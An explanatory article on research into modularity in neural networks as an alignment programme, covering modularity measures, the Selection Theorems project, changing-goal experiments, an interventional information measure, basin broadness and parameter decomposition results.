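| n-cut or Q of the weight graph | Weights | Reversing signs, or multiplying all weights by the same number | Rescaling changes the score of an identical function |
| Clusters of correlated units | Activations | Rescaling, or adding a constant to a unit | Groups units that share a cause but not a computation |
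| Normalized gradient similarity | Gradients over many inputs | Rescaling | Misses units where the slope is near zero |
| Attribution patching | Pairs of prompts, activations and gradients | Rescaling | Misjudges large changes when the effect is not linear |
| Setting a group to zero | A task and a chosen group | Rescaling | Backups hide damage, and abnormal activations exaggerate it |
| Learned weight masks | A frozen network and examples of a subtask | Rescaling | The mask can find a solution that the full network does not use |
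| Co-occurring autoencoder features | Activations on text | Rotating the activations and the autoencoder together | Groups features by topic, whether or not they interact |
| Local interaction basis | Activations and gradients | Any reversible linear change of a layer's coordinates | Cannot separate features in superposition |

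## Modularity as an alignment research programme

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Some of them began studying modularity because a modular system might keep its goals, or its model of the world, in a part that people could find and check. *Selection Theorems* (McDougall, 2022) collects five posts on how to measure modularity and what selects for it. A selection theorem would state which internal structures a process such as evolution or gradient descent tends to produce. Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and Avery began the project at AI Safety Camp 2022, with John Wentworth as their mentor.

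### From selection to inspection

The hope behind the project depends on four premises:

1. Selection reliably produces modules under conditions that researchers can state in advance. This is an empirical claim.
2. The modules correspond to things people want to check, such as goals or world models. This is also empirical.
3. Researchers can define a module in a way that picks out the right parts of any network. The definition is a conceptual matter, but whether it works on real networks is empirical.
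4. A module does the same job in the whole system as it does when researchers study it separately. This is empirical too.

If all four hold, researchers could predict a system's parts before examining it and then inspect them one at a time. As an example of how this might help, the team described developers training a weak system, finding the parameters that hold its goals, freezing them, and letting the rest of the system become more capable. The team strongly doubted that this would work and offered it only to explain their interest in modularity.

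### Changing goals

The project started from a hypothesis in biology that modular systems evolve because their goals change in modular ways. Kashtan and Alon tested it in 2005 with tiny networks whose input was a four-by-two grid of pixels. They used a genetic algorithm, which copies, mutates and selects networks, to evolve networks that detected whether the left and right halves both contained certain patterns. Networks evolved for this fixed goal were not modular. When the goal kept switching between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined their outputs.

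The team's explanation was that a modular network can adapt by changing fewer parameters. If the final part contains 10 of the network's 100 parameters, the network can adapt by searching 10 dimensions instead of 100. But when the team tried to replicate the experiment, the networks were not modular with either fixed or changing goals, under any of the mutation rates, population sizes and selection strategies they tried. This was not an exact replication, because they had simplified the original selection strategy.

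They suggested that repeated switching between the same two goals might favour a non-modular network that handles that one switch well. Their search might also have been unable to find the modular solutions. A 2013 study of almost the same task produced modular networks by limiting the number of connections, and those networks adapted faster to a single change of goal. The team therefore proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set with common subtasks, so that no network could adapt to one particular switch.

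They also needed to define a modular change of goal, and they called a change modular if two networks could solve the old and new goals while differing in only one module. A commenter pointed out that a network may need only 10 percent of its parameters for any task, so almost every change would count as modular if only those parameters changed. The team accepted the objection.

### Ten proposed experiments

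The team had more ideas than people to test them, so they published a list of ten experiments for others to run. Six have at least a close counterpart, although some of the counterparts are older than the list:

| Proposed experiment | Closest result |
|---|---|
| Test whether modular solutions lie in broader regions of low loss | The team's first tests on the pixel task supported this |
| Penalize long connections | Liu and colleagues found that neurons with similar functions became neighbours |
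| Add parameters | Comparisons of language models show no consistent effect of size |
| Measure networks before training | Filan and colleagues found almost no clustering in small image classifiers |
| Add noise to the inputs | Qian and colleagues got separate pathways by adding noise to neurons instead |
| Compare several measures on one simple network | Lange and colleagues found that upstream and downstream measures disagree |

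The other four were to train image classifiers on randomly changing goals, repeat Kashtan and Alon's separate experiment with logic gates, study subtasks that depend on one another in sequence, and build tools for visualizing broad regions of low loss. The team already had a reason to compare measures, because in their own work a score based on weights could indicate significant modularity where one based on derivatives indicated none.

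### The search for a "true name"

Wentworth uses "true name" for a definition that captures the concept itself and so keeps working where a rough proxy would fail. The team argued that neither Q nor the n-cut is the true name of modularity, because both describe wiring rather than the flow of information. For example, the weight graph leaves out biases, which help determine whether a ReLU neuron fires.

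Mutual information, the obvious replacement, measures how many bits one neuron's activation provides about another's. Like correlation, it cannot distinguish communication from a common cause. Suppose a network counts ducks and shadows in two separate pathways. If ducks cast many of the shadows, the pathways have high mutual information even though neither sends information to the other.

Subtracting the information that both neurons share with the input doesn't help. Every activation in an ordinary network is fully determined by the input, so the subtraction always leaves zero. The team's solution was to intervene. They would set neuron B to values it takes in normal operation, but independently of the current input, and record how neuron C responds:

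I(B → C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(B = b)) log₂[P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c)].

The sum covers all values b and c, and "do" means the researcher sets the value. Suppose the input A is a fair coin flip and both B and C copy it. The mutual information between B and C is 1 bit, but setting B has no effect on C, so the new measure is 0. If C copies B instead, the measure is 1 bit.

The formula still fails in some simple cases. Suppose B copies A, and C is 1 only when A and B differ. C is then always 0 in normal operation, but changing B changes C on every input. If P(c) comes from normal operation, the formula divides by zero. If it comes from the interventions, C is 0 half the time whatever B is set to, so the measure is 0. Calculating the measure separately for each input would give the right answer here, 1 bit. The team had no proof that their formula was correct and had tried it only on a thought experiment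 with coin tosses.

They suggested turning this into a modularity score by measuring the exchange between the two groups in every possible division of the neurons. The division with the least exchange would define the modules, and the score would be the average exchange divided by this minimum. Even 20 neurons can be divided into two groups in 524,287 ways, so they proposed sampling divisions or searching with a proxy that takes less compute.

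One commenter objected that it is hard to estimate probability distributions over many neurons. The team replied that they would count how often each value occurred in the training data, since those are the frequencies the network encounters. They planned to sort activations into about ten ranges. This is practical for a pair of neurons, but ten neurons with ten ranges each have 10 billion possible combinations, and MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Almost every image could produce a different combination, so the counts would be of little use for measuring how two groups of neurons communicate.

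### Broad basins

The team also doubted that neurons were the right units, and their next post used features instead. The post was about basins, the regions of low loss around a solution. Gradient descent is probably more likely to find a broad basin than a narrow one, so if modular solutions had broader basins, training would tend to find them.

McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, consider a network that fits its training data perfectly. With the loss ½(f − y)², a small change δ in the parameters raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ, where the Hessian is

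H = Σₓ ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ.

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters on example x. Suppose the output is θ₁a(x) + θ₂b(x), and there are two training examples. If feature a is 1 on both, and feature b is 1 on the first and −1 on the second, the features are orthogonal. H then has two eigenvalues of 2, and any change in the parameters raises the loss. If b equals a, the eigenvalues are 4 and 0. One is zero because raising θ₁ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. Having fewer independent features therefore makes the basin broader. Having features with smaller values also makes it broader. This extends *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, which linked flat basins to linear dependence among the gradients for different training examples.

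The argument gives a count of features but doesn't show that they form modules. Ten independent features could be divided into two groups or completely intermixed. In the comments, Bushnaq called the mathematics a hint that orthogonal features are the right units, not a derivation. The idea later contributed to the local interaction basis.

A commenter named carboniferous_umbraculum objected that most networks have several outputs, so the loss's second derivatives enter the formula and can mix the outputs. Bushnaq asked whether any loss used in practice does this, and the commenter conceded that the point mattered less than it had seemed. But cross-entropy with softmax, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, does mix outputs, because its second derivatives include a term −pᵢpⱼ for each pair of predicted probabilities.

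*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* makes a different criticism. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs tell us little about the network, so it is more useful to study directly how the outputs respond to the weights. A reply to that post argues that second derivatives also miss much of a basin's shape. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have a second derivative of zero at w = 0, but their basins differ in width:

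| Loss | Second derivative at 0 | Width of the region with loss below 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 0.002 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.063 |
| w⁶ | 0 | 0.2 |

Singular learning theory measures these differences and predicts which solutions a Bayesian learner will prefer. The reply uses it to defend the general intuition about broad basins, while acknowledging that real training is not Bayesian. Bushnaq and colleagues later used the same theory to argue that modular networks tend to be more degenerate.

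### Splitting weights into components

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues switched from looking for groups of neurons to splitting up the network's weights. They treat all the weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and look for components P₁, P₂ and so on that add up to θ. A component can involve many neurons in several layers, and two components can share a neuron or even split a single weight between them.

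They train the components with three losses:

- Faithfulness penalizes any difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- Minimality uses gradients to estimate which components matter most for each input, runs the network with only those, and penalizes any change in the output.
- Simplicity penalizes components whose weight matrices have high rank, meaning that they act on many independent directions.

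In the earlier example of three features stored in two dimensions, the weight matrix has three columns, one for each feature's direction. It can be split into three matrices that each keep one column and set the others to zero. When only the first feature is active, deleting the other two matrices does not change the output. SVD could not find this division, because a matrix with two rows has at most two SVD components.

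The method recovered the known structure of three small models. In the first, which represented five features in two dimensions, the components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the true columns (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11 percent too short. The second used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, and the method found a component for each function. The third split the neurons between two layers, and the method still worked, although more components combined two functions. The method was sensitive to its settings, and each component could take as much memory as the whole network, so it was suitable only for toy models.

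*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computing resources needed by using components of rank one, each confined to a single weight matrix. A second network predicts how important each component is for a given input, as a number g from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. The lower g is, the more the component can be weakened, from not at all at g = 1 to complete removal at g = 0. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapted the method to text, where the same word can matter more in one position than in another.

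Random weakening catches errors that deleting all the unimportant components together would miss. If one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so both appear unimportant. Weakening them by different amounts reveals that the output depends on each.

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues made the test harder by searching for the most damaging combination of weakened components. In a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 active components. An average of 205 of them, or 2.1 percent, mattered for each token. Many had recognizable roles, and components in attention layers often spanned several heads. They also used the components to manually edit how the model predicts emotions.

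The decomposition is trained to use few components, so the 2.1 percent is not an independent measure of modularity. How well those components reproduce the model is better evidence, and the results are mixed. Keeping only the important components raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The decomposition withstood 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations fairly well but failed completely at 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but they don't claim to have reached the right level.

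### What the programme has produced

The programme has not produced a theorem that predicts when training will create modules. The closest result, on basin breadth, applies near a perfect solution and concerns features rather than modules. The information measure remained a proposal. The failed replication is weak evidence against the changing-goals hypothesis because its procedure differed from the original. Parameter decomposition is the most developed tool, but it came from larger teams and drew on work about superposition and sparse autoencoders, so the 2022 project deserves only part of the credit.

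In 2022 the researchers thought they had made fast progress for newcomers to alignment, but they soon reported that experiments were lagging behind theory. When a commenter asked whether broad basins could help to align an AI's values, Bushnaq replied that the team was "far off from being able to make any concrete claims about selection dynamics".

Another commenter thought the project was confusing modularity with specialization. The commenter argued that organs are compact because food, oxygen and signals have to travel through the body, whereas a neuron in a computer can connect to any neuron in the next layer just as easily. Networks could therefore have specialized parts without separate wiring, and a search for wiring groups would miss them. The team replied that distance could not be the whole explanation, because some artificial networks are modular too. That reply depended on clusterability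 results. The team noted elsewhere that Daniel Filan had told them these results did not hold under a different measure.

Work on parameter decomposition supports part of this criticism, since its proponents argue that even a simple fact such as "the sky is blue" may be stored across many neurons in several layers. They still assume some modularity but acknowledge that realistic networks may not contain separate mechanisms.

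The components found so far are also much smaller than the goals and world models that motivated the project. For example, one pair of components detects "it" followed by a form of "to be". Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to cluster components into larger ones but rarely used it, because single components were usually interpretable. No one has yet tested whether thousands of components combine into anything as large as a goal.
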